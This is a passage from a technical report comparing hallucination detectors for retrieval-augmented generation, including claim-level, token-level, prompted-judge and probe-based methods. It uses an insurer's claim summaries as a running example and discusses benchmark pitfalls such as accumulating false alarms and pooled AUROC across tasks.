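Developers can use this strategy with different detector models. The Ragas toolkit's current guide to the metric, *Faithfulness*, keeps the same formula, and the documentation also includes a variant in which a language model extracts the claims and HHEM checks them.

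The scoring rule can matter more than how claims are extracted. DeepEval, another toolkit, lowers its faithfulness score only for claims that contradict the source, so the assistant's £250 would pass. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on this measure. Answers written without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict.

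### Tokens

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) checks individual tokens. It joins the passages, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens, and ModernBERT gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated. The detector then merges neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span. In the claim summary, it should ideally highlight "approved". It processes every token together with the rest of the response, unlike a detector that checks sentences in isolation.

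On RAGTruth, the larger version reached an F1 of 70% for flagging hallucinated answers and 60% for hallucinated summaries, of which it caught only 56%. It scored lower at locating the errors, with an F1 of 64% on answers and 45% on summaries, measured by the overlap between the spans it marked and those the annotators marked.

Marking individual tokens is awkward when the error is a missing condition. If an answer leaves out a 30-day limit, no particular word is wrong, so the detector has no obvious token to mark.

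### Supplying the question

HHEM has no separate input for a question, so Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, added the question to the retrieved passages and found that the results improved. But HHEM may then treat the question as evidence. If a customer asks, "Why do I have to pay the first £250?", the £250 becomes part of the source, and an answer that repeats it may pass even if the retrieved passages don't mention it.

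The Lynx prompt guards against this by labelling the question "THIS DOES NOT COUNT AS BACKGROUND INFORMATION". That instruction could be too strict for answers that rely on a premise in the question, such as the "No" to a customer who will be away for six weeks.

Detectors can reject very short correct answers even with the question attached. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, gave an entailment model the source and question together, and it wrongly flagged answers such as "two". It is better to check the full statement that the answer makes, as Rashkin and colleagues' annotators did. The extraction step in Ragas can write out that statement because its prompt includes the question, though the language model may introduce a mistake while rewriting.

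### Why long responses draw more false alarms

Suppose a detector checks each sentence and flags the response if any sentence fails. It wrongly flags a faithful sentence with probability a, so a faithful sentence passes with probability 1 − a. If these mistakes are independent, all n sentences of a faithful response pass with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance of a false alarm on the response is therefore

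1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

At a = 3%, the detector would wrongly flag 5.9% of faithful two-sentence answers and 26.3% of faithful ten-sentence summaries. To bring the summary figure down to 5.9%, the insurer would need a detector that wrongly flags only 0.6% of faithful sentences. If the ten sentences were split into 30 claims, the same 3% error rate would lead the detector to flag 60% of faithful summaries. The error rate per claim would have to fall to 1% to bring that back to 26%.

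Requiring two flagged sentences instead of one would cut the false alarms on ten-sentence summaries to 3.5%, but it would also miss most summaries with a single false sentence. Suppose the detector catches a false sentence 80% of the time, and one of a summary's ten sentences is false. The one-sentence rule flags that summary 85% of the time, including cases where the detector misses the false sentence and flags a good one by mistake. The two-sentence rule flags it about 20% of the time.

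A detector's mistakes are rarely independent. An unfamiliar abbreviation in a claim file might cause several false flags in the same summary, and this clustering lowers the false-flag rate for whole responses. For ten sentences and a = 3%, that rate could be anywhere from 3%, if all the mistakes fall in the same summaries, to 30%, if no summary has more than one. The insurer should measure this rate on its own summaries, grouped by length.

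The error rate per sentence may also rise in longer responses, because later sentences depend on earlier ones. "It is still pending" is hard to verify without knowing what "it" is. Checking sentences separately can also hide errors. Suppose Mr Shah is the policyholder and a neighbour has asked for £600 for a damaged ceiling. If the summary reads, "Mr Shah reported the leak on 4 March. He has asked for £600," the second sentence is false, but it may pass when checked alone because it matches the neighbour's request.

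Replacing each pronoun with the name it stands for before checking didn't improve accuracy when Tang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets. They had GPT-4 make the replacements, which changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences. GPT-4's average score as a detector stayed the same, and their best small model lost 0.6 points. They suggest that models can often guess the reference when the source is about the same subject. They still expect the step to help when a system has to search for evidence sentence by sentence, since a search for "he has asked for £600" doesn't include the person's name.

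### HalluMix

Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) compared seven detectors in *HalluMix*, a benchmark of 6,500 examples, about half of them hallucinated. A third of the examples are answers to questions, a third are summaries, and a third are pairs of short texts from entailment datasets. Quotient Detections is an LLM judge that works sentence by sentence, and the Azure and Vertex AI detectors are closed services from Microsoft and Google. The table gives each detector's inputs and its accuracy on the whole benchmark and on three of its datasets: SQuAD (short answers), CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) and GovReport (summaries of long government reports).

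| Detector | Source | Question | All | SQuAD | CNN/DailyMail | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | List of passages | Not used | 0.821 | 0.920 | 0.753 | 0.597 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | List of passages | Not used | 0.808 | 0.912 | 0.813 | 0.509 |
| Lynx (8B) | One text | Required | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.822 | 0.943 |
| Ragas faithfulness | List of passages | Required | 0.787 | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.703 |
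| Azure Groundedness | List of passages | Optional | 0.784 | 0.912 | 0.817 | 0.500 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | One text | Not used | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.881 | 0.915 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | List of passages | Not used | 0.727 | 0.890 | 0.936 | 0.882 |

Emery and colleagues entered "None" when an example had no question. They joined the passages with blank lines for detectors that accept only one text. Azure's figures exclude 304 of the longest examples, which it couldn't process.

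MiniCheck was slightly ahead of Lynx on SQuAD but far behind on GovReport. Emery and colleagues conclude that checking sentence by sentence suits short texts, while processing everything together suits long ones. The full results are more mixed. MiniCheck led on the entailment pairs, with accuracies of 85–97% to Lynx's 66–76%, but Lynx beat it on four of the five question-answering datasets, two of which, DROP and PubMedQA, also appear in Lynx's training data. The two were almost level on news summaries from CNN/DailyMail, and the large gaps appeared only on government reports and research papers. For a short claim summary, the GovReport result may be little help in choosing between them.

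MiniCheck and Quotient Detections caught nearly all the hallucinated summaries, so their mistakes there were mostly false alarms. In a set that is half faithful, a program that flags everything scores 50%, and MiniCheck scored roughly that on GovReport. Emery and colleagues attribute this to lost references between sentences. A simpler explanation, which could account for much of the result, is that false alarms accumulate across sentences. By the false-alarm formula, a detector that wrongly flags 15% of faithful sentences would flag 96% of faithful 20-sentence summaries. The HalluMix results can't distinguish between the two explanations because nobody reran the detectors with the neighbouring sentences included.

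The benchmark's construction also favours whole-response detectors. Emery and colleagues made each hallucinated summary by pairing a real summary with an unrelated document, so almost every sentence is unsupported and a detector can succeed by recognising that the two texts are about different things. The insurer needs to catch one false sentence in an otherwise good summary. HHEM reached 91.5% on GovReport, but the version Zhang, Wang and Meng tested caught only 32% of HaluEval's hallucinated summaries, where the errors affected less of the text.

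Emery and colleagues also added ten irrelevant passages to each faithful example but none to the hallucinated ones, where a passage might have accidentally supported the hallucinated claim. A detector that flags more responses when the source is longer and noisier therefore loses accuracy on the faithful half of the benchmark but not on the hallucinated half. Emery and colleagues all work for Quotient AI, which makes the top-ranked detector. That detector leads MiniCheck and Lynx by 1.3 points, which is too little to base a purchase on when its maker designed the benchmark.

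### When the source doesn't fit

Some detectors appear to fail on summaries because they are given too little of the source. Faujdar and Kadvani tested five methods that run on a laptop without a graphics processor: an entailment model, three measures of how closely the response resembles the source, and a combination of entailment and similarity. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.873 on HaluEval's answers, but all five methods scored between 0.469 and 0.574 on its summaries, which is close to guessing.

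However, the entailment model received only the first 800 characters of each document, and the median document had 3,458. Doubling the limit to 1,600 raised its AUROC on summaries from 0.567 to 0.629. Doubling the limit again to 3,200 lowered the AUROC to 0.577, because most inputs exceeded the length the model was built for.

Faujdar and Kadvani then used the SummaC approach with larger pieces. They split each document into 800-character chunks and each summary into sentences, ran the same entailment model on every pair of chunk and sentence, and kept the highest support score for each sentence. Averaging these scores across a summary gave an AUROC of 0.683. Taking the lowest score gave 0.633, so the rule most sensitive to a single bad sentence ranked summaries less well overall.

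The gain required about twenty times as many runs of the model. At the measured speed of 3.9 responses a second in one pass, each summary would take roughly five seconds. The insurer could accept that delay for claim summaries that staff read later, but perhaps not for a customer waiting in a chat.

The experiment made the detector cover far more of the document and, at the same time, had it check each summary sentence separately. Some of the improvement probably comes from coverage alone, as the gain from the 1,600-character limit suggests. The insurer can easily check coverage on its own system by logging how much of each claim file reaches the detector. One of the similarity models in the test cuts its input at 256 tokens by default, and a detector with a similar limit would never process the later pages of a long file.

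## The choice of model behind the detector

Faujdar and Kadvani improved their results by keeping the same entailment model and changing how they fed it the text. The insurer could instead keep the procedure and swap in a better model. Before paying for either change, it should know which usually improves results more, and whether a procedure that suits one model also suits another.

### Claims and whole summaries with thirteen models

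*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 detector models on four sets of summaries. Seven were trained detectors, the smallest being HHEM-2.1-Open, with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other six were general-purpose language models prompted without examples, ranging from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose sizes are not public.

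Each model checked the summaries both as a whole, giving a single verdict, and claim by claim, after Llama-3.3-70B had broken the sentences into claims. The language models used the Ragas prompt for claims. For whole summaries they used two prompts, one from FACTS Grounding, a public ranking of language models by faithfulness, and an older one with an instruction to reason step by step.

The summaries came from RAGTruth, FaithBench, a set of meeting summaries and a set of news summaries by systems older than ChatGPT. The table gives each language model's balanced accuracy, averaged over the four sets.

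| Detector model | Claims, Ragas prompt | Whole summary, FACTS prompt | Whole summary, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B did about nine points better on claims than on whole summaries, while GPT-4o did about four points worse. A developer who chose the best strategy for the small model and then upgraded to GPT-4o would be using the weaker strategy for the new model.

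Overall, the model matters more than the strategy. Differences between the six models account for about 80% of the variance among these 18 averages, and differences between the three columns for only 2%. The rest comes from particular models doing unusually well or badly in particular columns. But most of the gap between models is between small and large ones. Among the four larger models alone, the model accounts for 38% of the variance and the column for 29%. An insurer that has already settled on a large model can therefore gain almost as much from testing strategies and prompts as from comparing large models.

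The columns differ in their prompts as well as their strategies, so the effect of splitting is hard to isolate. Qwen-2.5-72B gained eight points on whole summaries from a change of prompt alone. Wording has mattered less in other settings. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) varied the questions put to jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities instead of text. Questions tailored to each benchmark raised AUROC by only 0.006 over generic ones. However, the tests covered ten kinds of failure, and only six of the 44 benchmarks concerned hallucination.

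They tried 15 to 40 ways of questioning jev on each benchmark, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck. They therefore picked the best one on half of the examples and measured it on the other half. The insurer should do the same when it compares prompts.

### Why splitting hurts some models

Checking one claim is easier than checking a whole summary, so a weak model has a lot to gain from splitting the summary into claims. A strong model can already handle the whole summary, and splitting introduces errors. Suppose a faithful summary reads, "The adjuster estimated repairs at £2,400, which the insurer has yet to approve." The extraction step might reduce this to "Repairs cost £2,400." A careful judge would reject that claim, because the file gives only an estimate.

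These mistakes limit even a perfect judge, and they add up over a summary just as false alarms on single sentences do. If the extraction step garbles 2% of claims independently, the judge would wrongly flag about 15% of faithful summaries with eight claims. The four larger models all worked from the same extracted claims, so this limit may explain why they scored within about two points of each other on claims, but nine points apart on whole summaries with the FACTS prompt.

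Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found a similar pattern in fact-checking, where a system searches for evidence before it gives a verdict. They split claims from Wikipedia with three prompts. The prompt that split most finely raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a small trained detector, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered the balanced accuracy of the 7B version of MiniCheck from 80.0% to 71.1%. The results differ partly because AlignScore was already close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, so it could not fall much. Hu and colleagues also read cases in which splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. They found claims that had lost their context, used vague references such as "this event", repeated trivial facts or changed the original meaning.

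Correcting the split claims before checking them can recover some of the lost accuracy. In a test on ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 65.3% without splitting and 57.9% with the finest splitting. The figure rose to 67.0% when a language model first reviewed and corrected the split claims. This is a small gain over not splitting, and it requires several more model calls per response.

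Splitting summaries into claims for small models but not for large ones is only a rough rule. The 7B MiniCheck is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, yet in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues it scored higher on whole summaries (73.5%) than on claims (71.2%). Splitting helped four of the seven trained detectors and hurt three, including AlignScore-base, one of the smallest in the test.

HHEM-2.1-Open scored 67.1% on claims and 65.8% on whole summaries, which seems to fit the rule, but all of that gain comes from FaithBench. On the other three datasets together, it scored higher on whole summaries (70.1%) than on claims (67.3%). Its whole-summary score on FaithBench is unusually low because the dataset's articles were chosen using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM.

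The small models' claim scores also depend on a much larger model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 67.8% when checking claims that Llama-3.3-70B had extracted. An insurer that can run the 70B model could also use it for the verdict, and on these datasets the 70B model would have scored 73% or 74% by checking whole summaries. The comparison did not include an 8B model that extracted its own claims, which an insurer with a small budget would need.

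All four datasets contain summaries, so they are weak evidence about whether to split answers based on policy documents. The models are also old. If the explanation is right, splitting should be even less necessary with newer, stronger models. The insurer can test this in an afternoon by running its own judge with and without splitting on the same labelled responses.

### Annotated responses to the same source

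The best model in the comparison, o3-mini, scored only 68.8% on FaithBench when it read whole summaries with the FACTS prompt. Tamber and colleagues raised its score to 84.0% with FaithJudge, which relies on existing human annotations. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries by different generators. To judge one summary, o3-mini also received the other nine, along with the hallucinated spans that annotators had marked in them, the matching parts of the article and the label for each span.

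With annotated summaries of the same article in its prompt, the judge caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. Adding more annotated summaries mainly helped it catch more errors. Part of the reason may be that generators tend to make mistakes about the same passage. If an article describes a record that five golfers set together, and three annotated summaries credit it to one man, the judge can use the annotations to check for the same error in a new summary.

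The examples didn't help every model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.8% with them, no better than without them, whereas Qwen-2.5-7B beat its best earlier score by 14 points. The two models are almost the same size, so size alone doesn't show which strategy will help a model.

FaithJudge also works for answers, but the gain is smaller. It raised o3-mini's score from 81.6% to 85.4% on RAGTruth's answers and from 80.3% to 84.9% on RAGTruth's summaries.

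FaithJudge needs annotated responses to the same source, which a new claim file doesn't have, so it suits comparing generators better than checking live traffic. The insurer could pick 50 old claim files, have staff annotate several summaries of each, and rerun the judge on those files whenever it considers a new generator. Annotated examples from other files might still help a live judge apply the insurer's rules, but the FaithJudge results don't show whether they would.

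Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to rank ten generators. It ordered six of the 45 possible pairs differently from the human annotators, while Vectara's existing leaderboard, which uses HHEM, ordered 16 differently. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because the leaderboard covers more articles than FaithBench does.

Absolute hallucination rates are much less reliable than rankings of generators. Three FaithJudge judges checked the same 511 responses from o3-mini, a mixture of summaries, answers and business overviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29, o3-mini flagged 64 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94, yet all three ranked o3-mini first or second among three generators. An insurer that estimates its base rate from a single judge could easily be out by a factor of two or three.

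### Training a small judge

Tamber and colleagues used existing models without further training, but Parchiev and colleagues trained theirs on RAGTruth, and the results change the case for small models. All the detectors below score a whole response at once, so they differ in their model and training rather than in how they divide the text.

| Detector model | Answers: AUROC | Answers: F1 | Summaries: AUROC | Summaries: F1 |
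|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.761 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.935 | 71.4% | 0.918 | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.888 | 60.0% | 0.820 | 57.3% |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.869 | 60.6% | 0.828 | 57.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained | 0.816 | 51.4% | 0.630 | 14.0% |
| ModernBERT-large, trained | 0.802 | 48.9% | 0.622 | 27.5% |

Parchiev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones. The model was poor at checking summaries before training, but afterwards it did much better than GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model that was only prompted.

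On summaries, the probe reached 0.828 using the activations of the untrained Qwen3-4B, while the same model reached 0.642 when prompted for a verdict. The activations evidently contain much information about faithfulness that the prompted verdict doesn't reflect. Training either a probe or the model itself on labelled examples helps to extract that information.

How a developer trains a small classifier probably matters as much as its size here, so the low scores of DeBERTa and ModernBERT on summaries may not mean that compact classifiers are too small for the job. LettuceDetect also builds on ModernBERT, and it had an F1 of 60% on RAGTruth's summaries, more than twice the 27.5% in the table. Its developers trained it on token labels, which mark where the errors are. A developer who already has marked spans shouldn't reduce them to one label per response.

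Testing on RAGTruth also favours the models trained on it, because the training and test responses come from the same six generators and were labelled under the same annotation rules. A trained model can learn, for instance, how strict the annotators were about inferred details, while GPT-5.4-mini must infer this from its prompt. The gap was much narrower in a second test, on answers that Qwen3-4B wrote to SQuAD 2.0 questions, where the trained Qwen reached 0.870 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.846.

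Training on more general data has brought smaller gains. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-4B on 18,453 synthetic examples made from Wikipedia text, some with planted errors. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated responses and the F1 for faithful ones. Across six sets of answers and one of summaries, the average score rose from 76.7% to 79.7%, but on the summaries alone it fell from 76.3% to 75.9%. An insurer that buys or generates synthetic data to avoid labelling its own summaries should not expect a gain as large as the one Parchiev and colleagues saw.

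The smallest detector in that test, HHEM, shows how much it can help to train on data similar to the test data. Vectara had used RAGTruth's training examples to train HHEM, which scored 73.7% on answers from RAGTruth, ahead of every language model in the comparison, including OpenAI's o4-mini. Its average over all seven sets was only 57.6%.

A specialised model can still match a large general one across a wider range of texts. The *LLM-AggreFact* benchmark combines 11 datasets of summaries, answers and other claims. On this benchmark, *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 76.5% for Granite Guardian 3.3, an 8B model trained to detect hallucinations, and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such training, averaged 70.3%. It was six points behind GPT-4o on long answers but 13 points behind on CNN news summaries, so a small general model that seems good enough for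 answers may be much too weak for summaries.

### Time to reason

Many recent language models can reason at length before answering, which can improve a detector more than extra training does. When Liu, Yang and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-4B without extra training, its average score rose from 64.9% to 76.7%, four times the gain from training on their synthetic data, but each check took about 1.8 times as long.

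The benefit of reasoning varied widely between datasets. On FinanceBench, whose questions about company accounts often need a calculation, the score rose from 56.7% to 83.0%. It rose by only three points on answers in RAGTruth and by ten on summaries. Reasoning lowered the score of the larger Qwen3-32B on HaluEval's answers from 80.9% to 77.6%. For the insurer, reasoning is most likely to help with answers that require adding up amounts or counting days, such as checking whether six weeks exceeds a 30-day limit.

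Results for large models are similar on the summaries in VeriGray. Ding and colleagues tested prompted judges on individual sentences, leaving out the ambiguous ones and those that need outside knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 reached a balanced accuracy of 60.4%, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, reached 79.3%. DeepSeek-V3 was right in 90% of its flags, but it caught only 21% of the unfaithful sentences.

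Among the judges that did not use retrieved web pages, GPT-5 scored highest, at 82.5%. The trained detectors scored much lower, with 66.1% for the 70B version of Lynx, 61.7% for its 8B version and 60.8% for MiniCheck. Their developers had trained them on older data, whereas some of VeriGray's errors come from newer generators. The comparison may slightly favour GPT-5, because it was one of five models that Ding and colleagues used to find possible mistakes in the human labels. The annotators made the final decisions, but they rechecked a label only where a model's answer differed from it. Even so, a gap of 16 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

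### A frontier judge in late 2026

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with decision models on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. Decision models are a new type of product that picks one of several fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each. GPT-6 Sol and the two best decision models, jev and Perplexity's pplx-decider, all had a balanced accuracy between 82.5% and 82.7%, although pplx-decider cost about 1% as much as GPT-6 Sol. The three differed widely in the results that were averaged to get these scores.

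| | GPT-6 Sol | pplx-decider | jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses missed | 5.9% | 31.5% | 20.6% |
| Faithful responses wrongly flagged | 28.8% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Balanced accuracy, answers | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Balanced accuracy, summaries | 82% | 72% | 74% |
| Balanced accuracy, responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 80% | 54% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy alone would give the insurer little reason to pay for GPT-6 Sol to check answers. GPT-6 Sol scored eight to ten points higher than the decision models on summaries, but they offset that gap by scoring higher on RAGTruth's business overviews.

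The last row matters even more for an application with a good generator. On responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pplx-decider had a balanced accuracy of 54%. If it wrongly flagged 3% of their faithful responses, as it did overall, it caught only about one in nine of their hallucinated ones. These two generators made far fewer errors than the others in RAGTruth, so the figures rest on few hallucinations. But the direction is consistent with another result, in which pplx-decider caught 42% of the responses whose errors were all subtle and GPT-6 Sol caught 78%.

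GPT-6 Sol is not clearly better than older judges by this measure. In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 85.1% on RAGTruth summaries with the step-by-step prompt. The two experiments used different prompts, though, and Liu, Xue and colleagues tried only one, which asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict with no explanation. The labels may also understate a strong judge's accuracy, because the benchmark counts a correct flag as a false alarm when the annotators overlooked the unsupported detail. Rereading a sample of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms would show how often this happened.

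A model's price and brand are poor guides to how it will behave as a detector. Liu, Xue and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that is cheaper than GPT-6 Sol, as a decision model, and it wrongly flagged 70% of the faithful responses in RAGTruth. An insurer that tested Sol and then switched to Luna would have a very different detector, even with the same prompt.

### A trained small model or a prompted large one

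A trained small model is the better choice when the insurer has many labelled responses and its application changes slowly. A trained model with 4 billion parameters, which can run on one ordinary graphics processor, achieved the best AUROC scores on RAGTruth. Claim files contain personal details, and with a small model the insurer can check them without sending them to another company. The model's running costs are low, and its behaviour stays the same until the insurer changes it.

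The main obstacle is labelling. RAGTruth has about 15,000 labelled responses outside its test set, and few insurers could have staff annotate that many claim summaries. A probe may need fewer labels, and Parchiev and colleagues recommend probes when few labels are available. Relying on labels also makes the detector's policy harder to change. If the insurer trains its detector to reject all outside knowledge and later decides to accept definitions from its glossary, it has to relabel the affected examples and train again. With a prompted judge, it can rewrite one sentence of the instructions and rerun its tests.

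A prompted large model is the safer starting point for an insurer without labelled responses, especially for summaries. It needs a few hundred labelled responses for testing and choosing a threshold, but none for training. Results on VeriGray and on GPT-4's responses suggest that it is also better at detecting subtle errors and at checking responses from unfamiliar generators. However, it is slower and more expensive, and the insurer has less control over the model.

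Both kinds of detector need upkeep. Replacing the assistant's generator can weaken a small detector, because a better generator makes fewer errors, and subtler ones than those in the detector's training data. The detector will then flag fewer responses, either because the summaries have improved or because it is missing their errors. Staff can only tell which by reading some of the responses that it passes.

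A hosted judge can change even if the insurer changes nothing. Four of the six models that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested, including GPT-6 Sol, appeared in their logs under a general name with no version number. If the provider updates the model behind such a name, old test results may no longer apply. Where the provider offers a dated version, the insurer should use it and plan for when the provider withdraws it. A different prompt or strategy may also work better with the new version, as the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o shows.

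The insurer can handle all of these changes with one fixed test set of labelled claim summaries and policy answers. It should rerun the test whenever the generator, judge or prompt changes, and score summaries and answers separately. When the generator changes, the insurer should also add responses from the new one, because otherwise the detector will keep scoring well for catching errors that no longer occur.

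## Whether a detector fitted to one task works on the other

Suppose the insurer's staff have labelled 2,000 policy answers but no claim summaries. The insurer could train a detector on the answers and use it on the summaries too. Whether this works depends on transfer, which is how well a detector fitted to one task, dataset or generator performs on another. Fitting includes training, as well as using labelled examples to pick a threshold or to decide which layer of a model to read.

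To measure transfer from answers to summaries, a developer can fit one detector on answers and a second of the same kind on summaries, then test both on the same summaries. The gap between their scores is the performance lost by training on answers instead of summaries. The first detector's score on answers is a poor baseline, because summaries may be harder for every detector. Li and colleagues fitted SAPLMA, a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, separately to each dataset, so nothing had to transfer. Across four generators, its AUROC was still only 0.57–0.67 on news summaries, compared with 0.70–0.78 on retrieval-augmented responses.

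Many published results come from a single test set that mixes the tasks. A high score on such a test set doesn't show that a detector transfers, or even that it works on either task.

### How a mixed test set inflates scores

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 answers, 30% of them hallucinated, and 1,000 summaries, 10% of them hallucinated. A rule flags every answer and no summary, whatever their content. AUROC is the share of pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful response in which the hallucinated one scores higher, with ties counted as half. The 400 hallucinated and 1,600 faithful responses form 640,000 such pairs. The rule ranks 270,000 of them correctly and ties on 300,000, which gives an AUROC of about 0.66.

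| Hallucinated response | Faithful response | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Summary | 270,000 | 1 |
| Summary | Answer | 70,000 | 0 |
| Answer | Answer | 210,000 | 0.5 |
| Summary | Summary | 90,000 | 0.5 |

The pooled AUROC is (270,000 + 150,000) / 640,000 = 0.656. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the rule can't help the insurer decide which answers to block. The pooled AUROC is well above chance because answers contain more errors than summaries.

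Pooling can also make a good detector look bad. For example, a detector might rank responses perfectly within each task but give every summary a higher suspicion score than any answer. Its pooled AUROC would be only 0.578, even though it would make no mistakes with a separate threshold for each task. The insurer should calculate AUROC for each task and, if it needs one number, average the two.

### Probes and ReDeEP

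Detectors that use activations are especially exposed to this problem. A linear probe turns a vector of activations, **h**, into a probability of hallucination:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b))

Training chooses the weights **w** and the constant b that best fit the labels. But **h** also encodes the topic, the format and the kind of task. If one task has far more hallucinations than the others, a probe can lower its training error just by recognising that task.

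In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether the generator relied on the source or on knowledge stored during training. Their method uses a language model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, including the source, and its feed-forward networks, which hold much of the stored knowledge.

For each token of the response, the method calculates two scores:

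- The context score E starts from the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most. It is the cosine similarity between the average vector of those tokens and the vector of the response token. A low value suggests that the generator ignored or lost what the head found in the source.
- The knowledge score P compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after a feed-forward network. A large difference suggests that stored knowledge changed the prediction.

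The token's hallucination score is

α × (sum of P over chosen layers) − β × (sum of E over chosen heads)

and the response's score is the average over its tokens. For the £250 in the answer about burst pipes, E should be low, because the passage doesn't mention an excess, and P should be high. ReDeEP needs no large classifier, but a developer still has to use labelled data to choose the heads, the layers and the weights α and β.

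Sun and colleagues found that 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B had higher context scores on faithful responses than on hallucinated ones. They pooled RAGTruth's three tasks for this comparison, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than from faithfulness. On Llama-2-7B's responses in the RAGTruth test set, the method reached a pooled AUROC of 0.733, and a variant that compares longer chunks of text reached 0.746.

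### A rule that reads only the task

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) compared those results with a rule that flags every business overview and passes every answer and summary. For Llama-2-7B, the rule scored 0.712, slightly higher than SAPLMA at 0.704. In this test set, 82% of that model's overviews are hallucinated, compared with about 34% of its answers and summaries. For Llama-2-13B, the rule scored 0.809 and ReDeEP scored 0.818.

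Dubanowska and colleagues then scored ReDeEP on each task:

| Generator | Answers | Business overviews | Summaries | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.597 | 0.508 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

For every generator, the pooled score is higher than any of the three task scores. An insurer that chose ReDeEP for its pooled score of 0.818 would get a detector barely better than chance on summaries.

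RAGTruth's overviews are based on records in JSON, a structured data format, which makes them easy to recognise. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations detected whether a prompt contained JSON with an AUROC of 1.0, though this doesn't prove that ReDeEP or SAPLMA detects JSON. Developers can score a rule that uses only the task type as a baseline. If a detector hardly beats that rule on pooled data, its score isn't yet evidence that it can find hallucinations.

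### Training on one task and testing on another

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained probes on one RAGTruth task at a time. These are the AUROC scores of a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations:

| Trained on | Tested on answers | Tested on overviews | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.572 | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Overviews | 0.560 | 0.556 | 0.446 |
| Summaries | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.601 |

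The scores for transfer between answers and summaries, 0.533 and 0.528, are close to guessing. But the same probes reached only 0.572 and 0.601 on the tasks they were trained on, so they had little detection ability to transfer. Each test also uses only about 150 responses, so chance alone could move a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. The results may be weak partly because the researchers picked the layer that worked best on the pooled data rather than the best layer for each task.

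Two other classifiers are better evidence, because both worked on answers but failed on summaries. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained on Llama-3-8B's activations for answers and scored 0.739 on answers but 0.533 on summaries. A classifier that used a recoded version of Llama-2-7B's activations fell from 0.706 to 0.500. No probe trained on summaries scored much above 0.60 on summaries, so the study can't show whether transfer works from summaries to answers.

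Changing the dataset had a similar effect. Dubanowska and colleagues had each generator answer SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages, and Llama-3-70B labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. With Llama-2-7B, a linear probe scored 0.686 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD, 0.514 when trained on all of RAGTruth, and 0.509 when trained on RAGTruth's answers alone. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.506 on RAGTruth's answers and 0.492 on its summaries. SQuAD and RAGTruth's answers are both question answering, so a change of task can't explain the whole failure.

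ReDeEP's settings were also specific to a dataset. On Dolly, which includes both summaries and answers, its AUROC with Llama-3-8B was 0.622 when the settings were chosen on Dolly and 0.501 when they were chosen on RAGTruth.

### Probes on a model that reads the finished text

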